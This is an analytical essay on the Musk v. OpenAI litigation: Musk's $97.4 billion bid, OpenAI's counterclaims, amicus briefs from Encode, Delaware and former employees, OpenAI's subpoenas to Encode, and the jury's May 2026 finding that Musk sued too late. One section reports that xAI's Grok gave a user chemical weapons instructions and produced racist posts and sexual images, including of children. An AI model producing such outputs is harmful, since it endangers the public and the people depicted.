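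Musk also still has the postponed antitrust claims in California. Swift and Wilts (2026), who cover antitrust for the news service MLex, wrote in July that Judge Gonzalez Rogers had issued an order that could lead to a hearing of those claims, though they doubted their strength. After the May trial, she had made a remark unfavorable to a monopoly claim, saying that "there is a lot of competition in this particular industry".

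None of these cases is about safety or charity. Swift and Wilts described Musk as never shy about sending lawyers into court "to boost his AI business and target rivals", and his litigation record makes it easier to believe that he had a commercial reason for the charity case too. But that record is weak evidence of bad faith, because companies often sue each other over trade secrets. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* that Apple brought its own trade secrets case against OpenAI that July, four days before OpenAI asked xAI for its legal expenses.

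Competitors are also the natural plaintiffs in such cases. They have lost secrets or customers themselves, and nobody expects them to be disinterested. Musk's self-interest was more of a problem in the charity case because he said he was acting for the public.

### The bid for OpenAI's assets

On 10 February 2025, six days after the hearing on Musk's request for an injunction, his lawyer sent OpenAI's board an offer of $97.375 billion for the nonprofit's assets. The bidders were xAI and a group of investors, several of whom had large stakes in Musk's other companies. The nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, so a sale would have put a competitor in charge of that business. The board unanimously rejected the offer four days later.

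OpenAI called the offer a sham and gave several reasons:

- The letter included no evidence that the buyers had the money.
- None of the investors had examined OpenAI's finances.
- The price was apparently a joke about 974 Praf, a character in one of Iain Banks's science fiction novels.
- One of the investors, Ron Baron, had committed only $5 million. In a television interview Baron suggested that the purpose was to get "behind the wall" at OpenAI.

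OpenAI's theory was that the offer was not serious and that Musk made it to frighten investors during a funding round and to complicate the restructuring. OpenAI expected that it might have to value the nonprofit's interest in the business, and a public offer of $97 billion would make a low figure hard to defend. OpenAI quoted a news report that the bid raised "the floor for the nonprofit's valuation", and presented this as a harm.

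Musk's bid harmed OpenAI's investors, but perhaps not the charity. When a charity gives up control of a valuable business, a higher price is better for its beneficiaries, so a competitor who bids up the price for selfish reasons may still benefit the public.

The bid was harder to reconcile with Musk's lawsuit. He was asking Judge Gonzalez Rogers to keep charitable assets from passing to private owners while offering to buy them for a group that included his own for-profit company. She had already counted the offer against his claim of irreparable harm.

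### The counterclaim

OpenAI filed its counterclaims on 9 April 2025, two months after the bid. It accused Musk and xAI of unfair and fraudulent business practices under California's unfair competition law, and of interfering with its relationships with investors, employees and customers. Both claims rested on the bid. OpenAI cited Musk's other actions as signs of a long campaign of harassment that would continue unless a court stopped it. Those actions included the call for a pause, the request for documents, his attacks on X, and his first lawsuit, which he had withdrawn without explanation the day before a hearing on whether to dismiss it. OpenAI asked for money, including punitive damages, and for an order against further interference.

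Musk asked the court to dismiss the counterclaims, arguing that they targeted activity protected by the First Amendment, including his warnings to the attorneys general of California and Delaware (Law360, *Some OpenAI Defenses Nixed In 'Over-Litigated' Musk Suit*). On 12 August 2025 Gonzalez Rogers ruled that he had to face them (BNN Bloomberg, 2025). The law broadly protects what people say as part of a lawsuit, but she held that Musk's promotion of the bid in the media was too far removed from the courtroom to be covered (Mealey's, *Musk Must Mount Fight Against UCL Counterclaims In OpenAI Suit, Judge Says*, 2025).

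OpenAI's formal accusation of bad faith has survived one challenge but remains unproven. In ruling on that challenge, the judge took OpenAI's allegations as true and did not find that the bid was a sham. The May 2026 verdict did not resolve the postponed counterclaims.

### Musk's attempts to control OpenAI

The best evidence against Musk came from his own emails. In 2017 all four founders thought OpenAI needed a for-profit company to raise money, but disagreed about who would run it. Musk wanted to be chief executive, own a majority of the shares and choose most of the board. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". On 15 September his wealth manager, Jared Birchall, registered a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies.

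OpenAI's side added details that are harder to check. OpenAI alleged that Musk told Brockman and Sutskever he needed most of the shares because a colony on Mars would cost $80 billion. Altman testified that Musk first asked for 90% and later accepted less, but always insisted on a majority (DW). He also said that Musk wanted control to pass to his children after his death, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Altman was a defendant with his own reasons to make Musk look greedy, so these claims deserve less weight than the emails.

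Sutskever's objection at the time is more persuasive, because he wrote it years before anyone sued. He told Musk that he had said he didn't want to control the final AGI, but had shown in the negotiation that "absolute control is extremely important to you". Sutskever wrote that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", so it would be a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. After the talks failed, Musk proposed in late 2017 and again in early 2018 that Tesla absorb OpenAI, writing that Tesla was "the only path that could even hope to hold a candle to Google", but the others refused.

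Savitt also used the old emails to challenge Musk's commitment to openness. In January 2016, Sutskever suggested that OpenAI should start being less open as it got closer to building AI, and Musk replied "yup". When Savitt then asked whether xAI had open-sourced its advanced versions of Grok, Musk said, "No, but it will," according to Robertson.

This history is evidence about the merits as well as about motive. Musk had to prove that he gave money on the condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit, and a donor who proposes a for-profit version is less likely to have set that condition. Gonzalez Rogers had cited this history when she called his chances a toss-up. It could also help OpenAI show that he sued too late, because taking part in the for-profit talks of 2017 gave him early notice of where OpenAI might go.

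Musk had answers to some of this. A donor who offers to change the terms of a gift can still hold the charity to the original terms if it rejects the offer. When the talks broke down, Musk told the others to leave or to "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", which suggests that he thought the original terms still applied. He also testified that he had accepted the 2019 and 2021 investments because investors' returns were capped. He considered capped investment in a nonprofit's subsidiary consistent with a charitable mission, unless the cap was so high that profits were effectively unlimited (Piedmont Exedra). That position is coherent, but OpenAI's account of his 2017 plan mentions no cap on what Musk himself could earn.

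According to OpenAI's filing, Musk was offered shares in the new for-profit in 2019 and declined them. This helps him, because someone who only wanted to profit from OpenAI would probably have accepted.

I would not conclude from all this that Musk was faking his concern.

Musk was warning people about AI years before xAI existed. He may have feared AGI and trusted himself with it more than he trusted anyone else, in which case his fear and his ambition were both real. Axios reported that Savitt implied Musk's safety concerns "seemed to sharpen whenever someone else had the wheel". One would expect that from a man using safety as an excuse, but also from one who sincerely believed AGI would be safest under his control.

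### xAI's own safety record

In its counterclaims, OpenAI called Musk's record on safety, security and misinformation "dismal". It cited a 2024 study by the research group SaferAI of risk management at top AI companies, in which xAI scored zero out of five because it had published almost nothing on the subject. It also cited news reports that xAI's chatbot, Grok, had given a user detailed instructions for making chemical weapons and had told users that Musk and President Trump deserved the death penalty. OpenAI used these examples to explain why its employees would dread a takeover by Musk. It did not mention its own score in the SaferAI study, which readers would need to compare the two companies.

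Musk's lawyers tried and failed to keep xAI's safety record out of the trial, according to *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial*. Savitt made only modest use of the opportunity. He asked whether it was important to give AI systems good values, and Musk agreed. When he asked whether racist or sexist training material could do harm, Musk said that reading such things doesn't necessarily make anyone racist or sexist. Savitt also brought up Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, a law Musk and xAI had been fighting (Robertson).

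After two days of Musk's testimony, the jury had not heard about Grok's worst outputs: racist posts, sexual images of adults made without their consent, and explicit images of children. Axios suggested that OpenAI and Microsoft might be saving this material for later, or avoiding it because the law on chatbot behavior is so unsettled. OpenAI also sells a chatbot and might not have wanted a long argument about what chatbots do. The judge had insisted that the trial was not about the risks of AI, which gave Savitt another reason to be brief.

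Savitt had more success when he asked Musk what he knew about OpenAI. Musk's amended complaint had alleged that safety researchers were leaving OpenAI in large numbers and that the company had dissolved whole safety teams. But when Savitt asked what he knew about its safety protocols, Musk replied that a company seeking profit couldn't be safe. Asked about OpenAI's "safety card", he smiled and said, "Safety card? Why would it be a card?" The term is an informal name for a system card, which describes a model's abilities, limitations and safety tests. xAI publishes similar documents called model cards.

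Some of this was a quibble over a name. It was more damaging that Musk could not describe OpenAI's safety practices after making serious accusations about them. Savitt also brought up that Musk had once called OpenAI's safety staff "jackasses", which made it even harder to see him as their champion. Still, Musk's ignorance of OpenAI's safety practices is not evidence that they are good.

Musk told the jury that the way to keep AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from people trying to make money from it. He later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company. When Savitt asked whether the profit motive was a danger there too, Musk said it was an issue across the board. The concession hurt him but was consistent with his argument, because if profit makes AI companies careless, a careless xAI is an example of the problem. Savitt's evidence about Grok was a good reason not to put Musk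 in charge of AGI, but it gave the jury no reason to trust OpenAI with it.

### What a motive can prove

Motive was a legitimate subject for the trial because jurors may consider whether a witness stands to gain from being believed. Musk's word also mattered more than a plaintiff's usually does. He had no signed agreement, so part of his case depended on his own account of what the founders had promised him and when he realized they had broken the promise. Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy called him "the witness whom no document and no other witness corroborates" in her closing argument. Musk's lawyer, Steve Molo, similarly attacked Altman's honesty.

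Doubts about Musk could not weaken evidence from other people who had not written it to help him, because its meaning did not depend on who presented it in court. Brockman wrote in 2017 that a quick switch to a for-profit would make their commitment to the nonprofit a lie. Microsoft's Kevin Scott wondered in 2018 whether OpenAI's donors knew what it might build with their money.

Motive can also affect what a court does after finding a breach. Gonzalez Rogers had split the trial into two phases and kept the main financial questions for herself, according to Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* (2026). Musk wanted orders that would restore the nonprofit structure and remove Altman. Such orders are equitable relief, which a judge grants according to what is fair. Under the doctrine of unclean hands, a judge can refuse them to a plaintiff who has behaved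 badly in the same matter. A fake bid meant to disrupt OpenAI might trigger the doctrine, if OpenAI could prove it, but ambition or owning a competitor would not be enough. The case ended before the judge had to decide whether the doctrine applied.

None of this shows whether OpenAI broke a promise. When Gonzalez Rogers sent the lawsuit to trial in January 2026, OpenAI called the lawsuit part of an "ongoing pattern of harassment" (Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026)). She had also allowed OpenAI's counterclaims to continue. Her two rulings were consistent, because Musk could have made a sham bid to hurt a competitor and OpenAI could also have breached a charitable trust.

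The argument is weaker still as a reply to warnings about AI. Suppose a restaurant owner reports a competitor to the health inspector. The owner wants the competitor to close, but its kitchen may still have rats. The inspector should check the kitchen, though he has reason to doubt anything that only the owner claims to have seen. Similarly, Musk's rivalry with OpenAI is a reason to discount his unsupported claims about the company, but not risks that other people can investigate. Experiments on self-interested speakers help show whether real audiences make this distinction.

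### Musk's pledge to take no money

Musk answered the charge of self-interest most directly by giving up the money. In early April 2026 he asked that any award go to OpenAI's nonprofit, and later that month he told the court that he would seek none "for himself, xAI, or any fund that he controls" on the claims set for trial. He was responding to the judge's concern that he would use the trial to enrich himself, according to MLex's *Musk pledges no direct financial benefit in US OpenAI case* (2026).

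In a filing on 10 April, OpenAI called the change a "legal ambush" and accused Musk of "trying to recast his public narrative about his lawsuit" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Accuses Musk of ‘Ambush’ as $100 Billion-Plus Trial Looms*, 2026). It also objected that his new demand for Altman's removal raised many issues just weeks before the trial (Perlman, *OpenAI Says Musk Remedy Shift Leaves 'No Case Left To Try'*, 2026). The timing looks tactical, but Musk still made the promise to a court, and it meant giving up a claim to an enormous sum.

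The pledge counters the accusation that Musk sued to collect damages, but not the accusation that he sued to weaken a competitor. Taking as much as $134 billion from OpenAI's business and its main partner, undoing the company's structure and removing its chief executive would all have helped xAI, even if every dollar went to charity. The pledge also did not cover the antitrust claims, in which xAI was a plaintiff.

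Musk could have reduced suspicion about his motives by dropping the demand for Altman's removal, the request most easily mistaken for part of a personal feud. Some suspicion would have remained because, if OpenAI had unlawfully moved charitable assets into a business, any serious remedy would have taken money from that business or restricted it, which would have helped its competitors. A plaintiff without an AI company could have asked for the same orders without being suspected of seeking a commercial advantage.

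## What happened to outsiders who filed briefs

Most of OpenAI's critics did not own an AI company, but they had no donations to recover, so they would have struggled to show standing to sue. They could still offer the judge an amicus brief in Musk's case, as Encode, a small AI policy nonprofit, did in December 2024. Delaware's attorney general followed within a week, and twelve former OpenAI employees did the same in April 2025.

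Gonzalez Rogers accepted the first two briefs and refused the third. Reporters described Encode and the former employees as Musk's supporters, and OpenAI later demanded documents from Encode to find out whether it was working with him.

### Encode's argument about the public interest

Sneha Revanur founded Encode in 2020, when she was 15. By the time of the brief, Encode had more than 1,000 volunteers in 40 countries and had co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models. Its *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) asked to support the part of Musk's request that would stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit. It left the rest, about investors and shared directors, to Musk's lawyers. Musk's side consented to the filing, but OpenAI, Microsoft, Hoffman and Templeton did not. A Law360 list of court papers includes Microsoft's opposition to it.

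Before granting a preliminary injunction, a judge has to consider whether it would serve the public, and Encode addressed only that question. It began with the danger of AI. Altman had signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Encode added that the judge did not have to agree about extinction, because the public already had an interest in preventing biased algorithms, disinformation and job losses. It cited a 2023 survey in which 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, while 10% were more excited than concerned.

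Encode's central argument was about Delaware law. The directors of a Delaware charity have a special duty to advance its purpose, which for OpenAI meant safe AI that benefits humanity. OpenAI planned to hand control to a public benefit corporation. Encode pointed out that the corporation's directors would also have to weigh shareholders' interests and would owe no legal duty to the public.

Encode thought that two safeguards in particular would disappear. The first was a promise in OpenAI's charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful, like-minded project that came close to building AGI first. Encode asked how a company that had to seek a return for investors could legally do that. The second was the nonprofit board's power to cancel all equity in the company if safety required it, which Altman had mentioned in a text message in 2022.

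Encode argued that control over AGI was a charitable asset that the nonprofit should not sell at any price. If OpenAI was right that AGI might transform society and even make money meaningless, no buyer could pay enough for that control.

The legal contrast was accurate but may matter less in practice than Encode suggested. OpenAI's directors already had a charitable duty in 2019, when they moved nearly all its staff and intellectual property into a for-profit arm. Members of the public cannot sue to enforce such a duty, and few others can.

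Encode's reasoning was also awkward for Musk. He had started xAI as a public benefit corporation, the kind of company Encode did not want in control of AGI. Six weeks after the brief, xAI joined the $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI's assets, which the nonprofit would have been wrong to accept under Encode's argument. Encode relied on what OpenAI had told the public and its regulators, not on Musk's donations or anything the other founders had promised him.

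Encode also declared that no party's lawyer had written any of the brief, and that nobody except Encode and its own lawyers had paid for it.

In a press release two days after the filing, Encode (2024) published statements from two prominent computer scientists. Geoffrey Hinton, who had just won a Nobel Prize, said OpenAI had made safety promises and received tax benefits as a nonprofit. He said letting it abandon all that "when it becomes inconvenient" would send a bad message to others in the field. Stuart Russell said the nonprofit's board would be giving up its power to stop OpenAI from endangering humanity. Musk's name appeared in the release only in the case name. Russell later became Musk's paid expert at the trial, but that is not evidence of any arrangement in 2024.

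According to *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted Encode's amicus brief. This was a modest success, because she had agreed only to read Encode's argument, and judges often accept such briefs. Encode's motion cited an earlier case in which she had done so, and another in which the same court said that judges generally allow them with "great liberality".

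### Delaware's brief

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had authority to oversee OpenAI's nonprofit because it is a Delaware corporation. She told the court in her brief that the state was investigating OpenAI's planned restructuring, as Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025) reported. She could act against OpenAI herself whether or not Musk won.

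In his reply to Jennings's brief, Musk welcomed Delaware's investigation but argued that the state had neglected its job until then and could not protect the plaintiffs' interests (Mealey's, *Musk Says Delaware's Sudden Interest In OpenAI Comes Too Late*, 2025). Gonzalez Rogers accepted the brief and let Musk file his reply.

His last point was correct. xAI, one of the plaintiffs, was complaining about lost investors, and an official who oversees charities could do nothing about that. But he was also admitting that the plaintiffs wanted more from the case than protection for the charity, which was much the same as what OpenAI had been saying.

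Jennings kept her distance from both sides more successfully than the other filers, largely because it would have been hard to suggest that a state's chief legal officer was working for xAI. Her investigation ended in October 2025, when the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) announced that she did not object to a revised plan.

### The former employees' brief

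The twelve former employees asked to file a brief on 11 April 2025, five weeks after Gonzalez Rogers denied the injunction and two days after OpenAI filed its counterclaims against Musk. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represented them. Most had worked on AI safety or policy. The group included Daniel Kokotajlo, who had exposed OpenAI's practice of making departing employees promise never to criticize it.

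Twelve former OpenAI employees argued in their brief that taking control away from the nonprofit would "fundamentally violate" OpenAI's mission. According to Reuters' *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* (2025), they said executives had repeatedly told staff how important the nonprofit's oversight was. They also said many people had joined because of the mission. Musk could not have supplied this evidence himself because he left the board in February 2018. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* reported that the twelve had worked at OpenAI at various times between 2018 and 2024.

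One of them, the researcher Todor Markov, added a three-page declaration about Altman. Markov called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about how much he knew about the non-disparagement agreements. He had concluded that the charter was a "smoke screen" that attracted idealistic staff without restraining the company. Goldman (2025) quoted the declaration at length in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*.

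Gonzalez Rogers refused the former employees' brief on 1 May because it made factual assertions and did not help her with the legal issues. She did so in a footnote to her ruling on which of Musk's claims could continue. She did not say that the assertions were false or that the former employees were too close to Musk.

The judge treated the former employees' brief differently from Encode's largely because of timing. In December she was about to rule on an injunction, which required her to look at evidence and consider the public interest. By April she was deciding only whether Musk's allegations, if true, amounted to legal wrongs, so what executives had told their staff could not affect the result. Those promises were also made to employees, not to Musk. Even if OpenAI had misled its staff about its 2018 charter, that would not prove that Musk had attached conditions to his gifts in 2016.

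The refusal was therefore reasonable, but it left the former employees in a difficult position. Facts usually reach a court through testimony, so that the other side can ask questions, and in a civil case the parties normally call the witnesses. People who knew damaging facts about OpenAI could offer them in their own name and have the judge reject them, or they could testify as Musk's witnesses, which would have tied them to him more closely than any brief.

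People who filed briefs could also make a similar argument outside court, in a document without Musk's name on it. Less than two weeks after Lessig filed the brief, he signed an open letter against the restructuring, along with Hinton, Russell and former OpenAI employees. Fortune reported that the group also sent the letter to the nonprofit's board.

### Markov's attempt to show independence

Markov told Goldman in a direct message that he would "stand to lose a lot of money" if Musk won. Much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity.

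This is a better sign of independence than a denial of working for Musk, which anyone can make, because a person who was only after money would not usually attack a company in which he had invested his savings. Markov's statement also fits what is known about the case, since Musk wanted to undo the for-profit structure, which might well have reduced the value of employees' shares.

But Markov also had a financial connection to Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI where he was by then a researcher. In its response to the brief, OpenAI said that it was adopting the same structure as Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work", and xAI. This was partly a fair point about consistency, since if a public benefit corporation is an acceptable home for advanced AI at one company, it should be acceptable at another. But OpenAI was also pointing out that some of its critics worked for a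 competitor. Markov's OpenAI equity gave him an opposing interest, but readers could not tell which interest was larger without knowing what he stood to gain at Anthropic.

Markov had accused Altman of lying to him and his colleagues, so a skeptic would be more likely to suspect him of acting out of resentment than greed. His savings do not rule that out, because people sometimes accept a financial loss to hurt someone they are angry with.

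There is little sign that the statement changed how anyone treated the brief. Gonzalez Rogers refused it for reasons unrelated to motive. Readers of Goldman's article learned about Markov's equity, but Reuters did not mention it and described the whole group as backing Musk. Markov disclosed only his own equity, and only to one reporter. If all twelve had listed their holdings in OpenAI and its competitors in the brief itself, every reporter who covered it would have had the information. OpenAI did not go as far as saying that Musk had paid them.

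### How the filers became Musk's supporters

Encode could not request its own injunction. It could only comment on Musk's request, so if it wanted the judge to stop the restructuring, it had to support at least part of that request. The 30-word title of its brief specifies which part of the motion it supported.

Short headlines could make outsiders look like Musk's supporters. Gizmodo's *Godfather of AI Throws Support Behind Elon Musk's Lawsuit Against OpenAI* was about Hinton, whose statement concerned OpenAI's promises and did not mention Musk. The article quoted him accurately and described a "diverse coalition" against the restructuring, but someone who read only the headline would have thought a famous scientist had sided with Musk. The Decoder wrote that the former employees had filed "in support of" his lawsuit. Goldman's headline avoided the problem in a few words by saying accurately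 that they "asked to be heard" in it.

Government agencies were also described as backing Musk. In January 2025 the U.S. Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, told the court that companies cannot defeat a complaint about shared directors merely by saying that the overlap has ended. They took no position on Musk's factual allegations. Law360's *Feds Back Musk's Microsoft-OpenAI Board Overlap Concerns* (2025) reported this, but its headline left it out. Even one of the FTC's own commissioners referred to the filing as a statement "Supporting Elon Musk" in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*.

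These descriptions had some basis, since Musk would have benefited if the judge had followed Encode's advice. But a group can support a court order without supporting the person who asks for it. A tenants' group might back one landlord's lawsuit against another to keep a building from being demolished, and still think both landlords are bad.

A defendant can use the description of a group as Musk's ally, because it makes asking whether he funds the group seem natural. Answering takes the group time and usually a lawyer, even if the answer is no.

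### OpenAI's demands on Encode

In August 2025, eight months after Encode filed its brief, OpenAI served two subpoenas, which are legal demands for evidence. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that one was for Encode and the other was for its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, personally. A sheriff's deputy brought Calvin's to his home as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later said that deputies often do such work part-time and that someone had called Calvin beforehand to arrange the delivery.

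In October, after Calvin had complained in public, Kwon published the list of documents that OpenAI had demanded. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*, a post very critical of the company, transcribed all nine requests. The list refers separately to "You" and to Encode, so it probably comes from the subpoena to Calvin. OpenAI wanted:

- documents about any role that Musk had in founding Encode, and any money that he or his companies had given or considered giving it
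- documents about coordination with Musk, Meta, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, or the Future of Life Institute (the nonprofit behind the 2023 letter calling for a pause) on OpenAI or the lawsuit, as well as communications with them on those subjects
- the name of everyone who had funded Encode, with amounts and dates
- all documents about OpenAI's governance or structure and any change to it
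- all documents about SB 53, a California bill on AI safety, including any about coordination with Musk
- documents about Musk's possible involvement in an open letter to OpenAI
- documents about the February 2025 bid or any other attempt to buy OpenAI.

Kwon justified the subpoena by pointing first to the brief. He wrote that Encode had been one of the first outsiders to file "in support of Musk" and had not fully disclosed its funding. He thought it odd that a safety organization would side with Musk, and he wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a commercial interest in harming OpenAI. In his view, a group that inserts itself into a lawsuit should expect a subpoena. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reported that Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, said the company's critics continued to "duck, dodge, bob, and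 weave" about who was funding them.

Calvin replied that Musk did not fund Encode and was not behind SB 53, and that he and his colleagues had never spoken to Musk. He could accept OpenAI asking Encode about Musk, but he objected to handing over his private messages about a bill to regulate OpenAI while lawmakers were still debating it. Some of those messages were with legislators and former OpenAI employees. He believed OpenAI was using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

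OpenAI had some basis for asking about Musk. It had accused him of a campaign of harassment, and evidence that he had secretly paid nonprofits to attack the company would have been relevant. Encode's declaration in the brief covered only who had paid for the brief, so it did not rule out a donation from Musk to Encode's general budget.

Kwon's reason for suspicion was much weaker. Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied to him online that most of the AI safety community was skeptical of OpenAI's restructuring. If so, Encode's opposition needed no special explanation. Encode had also given its reasons in the brief and had been working on AI safety legislation before Musk filed his federal case.

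The requests about SB 53 and OpenAI's structure are the hardest to defend. The request about the bill mentioned Musk only as an example, so Encode would have had to hand over documents that had nothing to do with him. Kwon answered that asking for "all" documents is standard, and that lawyers on each side then negotiate the request down. That is often true, but a group as small as Encode, which had three full-time employees, has to find a lawyer and prepare objections first.

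Michael Page, a former litigator who had also worked at OpenAI, disputed Kwon's claim that the subpoenas were routine. Page had worked with several of the subpoenaed groups on the open letter against the restructuring. He wrote that nonprofits file amicus briefs all the time, that filing one does not make them a party to the case, and that subpoenas in response are highly unusual. He pointed out that Jennings had filed a brief too, and that by Kwon's reasoning she should also expect a subpoena. He thought OpenAI's counterclaims gave it a legal right to ask outsiders about Musk, but only through well-founded, narrow requests.

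### What the court did about it

Encode refused to hand over any documents. Calvin told Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, that Encode had denied in a formal response that Musk funded it, and that OpenAI had "not said anything since". This is compatible with Kwon's account that Calvin's lawyer had denied having some of the material and refused to answer other requests, and that the period for gathering evidence was over. The dispute seems to have ended there, without a ruling on whether Encode had to comply.

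Calvin said that a federal magistrate judge, who handles matters such as disputes over evidence, had chastised OpenAI. This ruling was about OpenAI's wider search for evidence. The judge had earlier let OpenAI investigate Musk's attempts to buy it. According to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, the judge reconsidered in August after seeing how much OpenAI was "attempting to drive through this opening". Koenig (2025), in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*, reported on 29 August that the judge had blocked further demands about the bid and any involvement by Meta or Zuckerberg.

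Three of the nine requests on Kwon's list touched on those subjects, so the ruling weakened OpenAI's position against Encode. It did not establish that OpenAI had meant to intimidate anyone. The journalist Timothy Lee, who said he had never heard of a company behaving like this in 20 years of covering such cases, thought OpenAI might simply have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. Kwon made that explanation less convincing when he defended the requests instead of withdrawing them.

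Encode gave up no documents, but Calvin called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life. Encode was one of the main supporters of SB 53, a California bill that would regulate OpenAI, and Calvin did not want a fight between Encode and OpenAI to distract from it. He kept quiet about the episode for weeks, including during the final debate on the bill, which the governor signed at the end of September.

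Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, also objected to how the company had treated Encode. He wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and warned that OpenAI should not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one", even though he also wrote that Musk was "certainly out to get us".

### Was filing worth it?

Encode's brief could do only limited good in court. Gonzalez Rogers denied the injunction because she was unsure that a charitable trust existed, and Encode had no special knowledge of that. Its brief addressed the public interest, a condition she thought Musk would meet if he could prove the trust. A commenter in the forum thread *Christ, why isn't OpenPhil taking any action* similarly doubted that any amicus could bring a special perspective on whether Musk and OpenAI had created a trust.

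Encode's brief may have helped in another way. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported that Gonzalez Rogers cited the "public interest at stake" when she offered an early trial, and Encode had asked her to consider the public interest. But the public harm she described most clearly was the misuse of tax-deductible gifts, which Musk's lawyers had raised and Encode had not. Hinton had mentioned OpenAI's tax benefits in the press release, but the brief did not. The judge also had Jennings's brief, and she could have reached the same view from Musk's papers alone.

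The more certain benefit was that the judge received the argument from Encode, which did not compete with OpenAI. Musk's claim depended on what the founders had promised him, while Encode explained why people who had never given OpenAI money might care who controlled it. That explanation would have held up even if every accusation about Musk's motives were true. Hinton's support brought it to a larger audience, though often under Musk's name.

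This benefit is fragile if a defendant can treat independent support as a sign of conspiracy. When many unconnected people raise a concern, it is normally harder to blame it on one man's rivalry. Kwon instead took Encode's agreement with Musk as a reason to suspect that the two might be connected. By that logic, each new critic makes the supposed network look larger.

Filing was probably not the main reason for the subpoenas, however. Page listed three other subpoenaed organizations that had filed no brief in Musk's case but had campaigned against the restructuring. Encode had also campaigned against it, so OpenAI might have subpoenaed it anyway. The brief mainly made the subpoena easier for OpenAI to justify in public. If Page is right, filing added fairly little to Encode's burden, and it was reasonable to accept that for a chance to influence an order that could have stopped the restructuring.

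The former employees fared worse. They exposed themselves to the same suspicion, and Markov made a serious personal accusation against the head of a company that held much of his savings, but the judge would not consider their brief. They might have done better to file in December, when she was weighing the public interest, and to address that question instead of what executives had told them.

Encode could have made itself less vulnerable by publishing a full list of its donors with the brief, which would have answered OpenAI's most reasonable question eight months early. But some donors to a group that criticizes powerful companies have good reasons to stay anonymous, and OpenAI could still have asked for everything else.

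## How a ruling on lateness was read as a ruling on safety

The nine jurors deliberated from 8:30 to 10:23 on the morning of 18 May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. They unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. They did not decide whether his donations had created a charitable trust or whether OpenAI had breached it.

The jurors were quick largely because the verdict form began with the statute of limitations. Once they found the claims late, no later question could change the result. They "didn't make it past the first question", according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). So the short deliberation is not a sign that they thought Musk's accusations were baseless.

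The court had already begun the phase of the trial about money. C. Paul Wazzan, Musk's financial expert, had been testifying for about an hour when the clerk interrupted to tell Judge Gonzalez Rogers that the jury was ready. She immediately adopted the advisory verdict, which also ended the money phase. "I've always said I would accept the jury's verdict," she said, Michigan Public (2026) reported, adding that a substantial amount of evidence supported it.

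### Working out the deadlines

To find the cut-off for each claim, take the date on which Musk filed it and count back by the time the law allows.

| Claim | Time allowed | Date filed | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | 3 years | 5 August 2024 | 5 August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | 2 years | 5 August 2024 | 5 August 2022 |
| Aiding and abetting, against Microsoft | 3 years | 14 November 2024 | 14 November 2021 |

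The claim against Microsoft has a later filing date because Musk did not name the company as a defendant until he expanded his complaint in November. His state court suit that February did not help him because he had withdrawn it.

Several reports mentioned only one deadline. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, for example, said Musk had missed a three-year window. FindLaw gave both deadlines, but said he would have met them if he had discovered the broken promise in 2022. That is true of the charitable trust claim, but for unjust enrichment he would have had to discover it after 5 August of that year.

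*How Musk Might Defeat the Statute of Limitations Defense* (Subburam, 2026) explains that OpenAI had to prove that the harm Musk claimed had occurred before the cut-off. Even if OpenAI proved this, Musk could save his claim by showing that, by the cut-off, he had not discovered the harm, had no facts that would have made a reasonable person suspect it, and could not have found such facts with reasonable diligence.

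Suppose a museum secretly sells a donated painting in 2018, and the donor first sees it on a stranger's wall in 2023. The donor's time to sue would run from 2023. If the museum had announced the sale in a newsletter it mailed to the donor, the time would probably run from 2018, even if the donor had thrown the newsletter away.

Musk had several early signs of OpenAI's commercial turn. OpenAI announced its for-profit arm in March 2019, and Altman had sent Musk the terms beforehand. Musk admitted at trial that he had known about Microsoft's $1 billion investment that year. In September 2020 he wrote on Twitter that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". The post strongly suggests that he was already suspicious nearly a year before the earliest of the three cut-offs.

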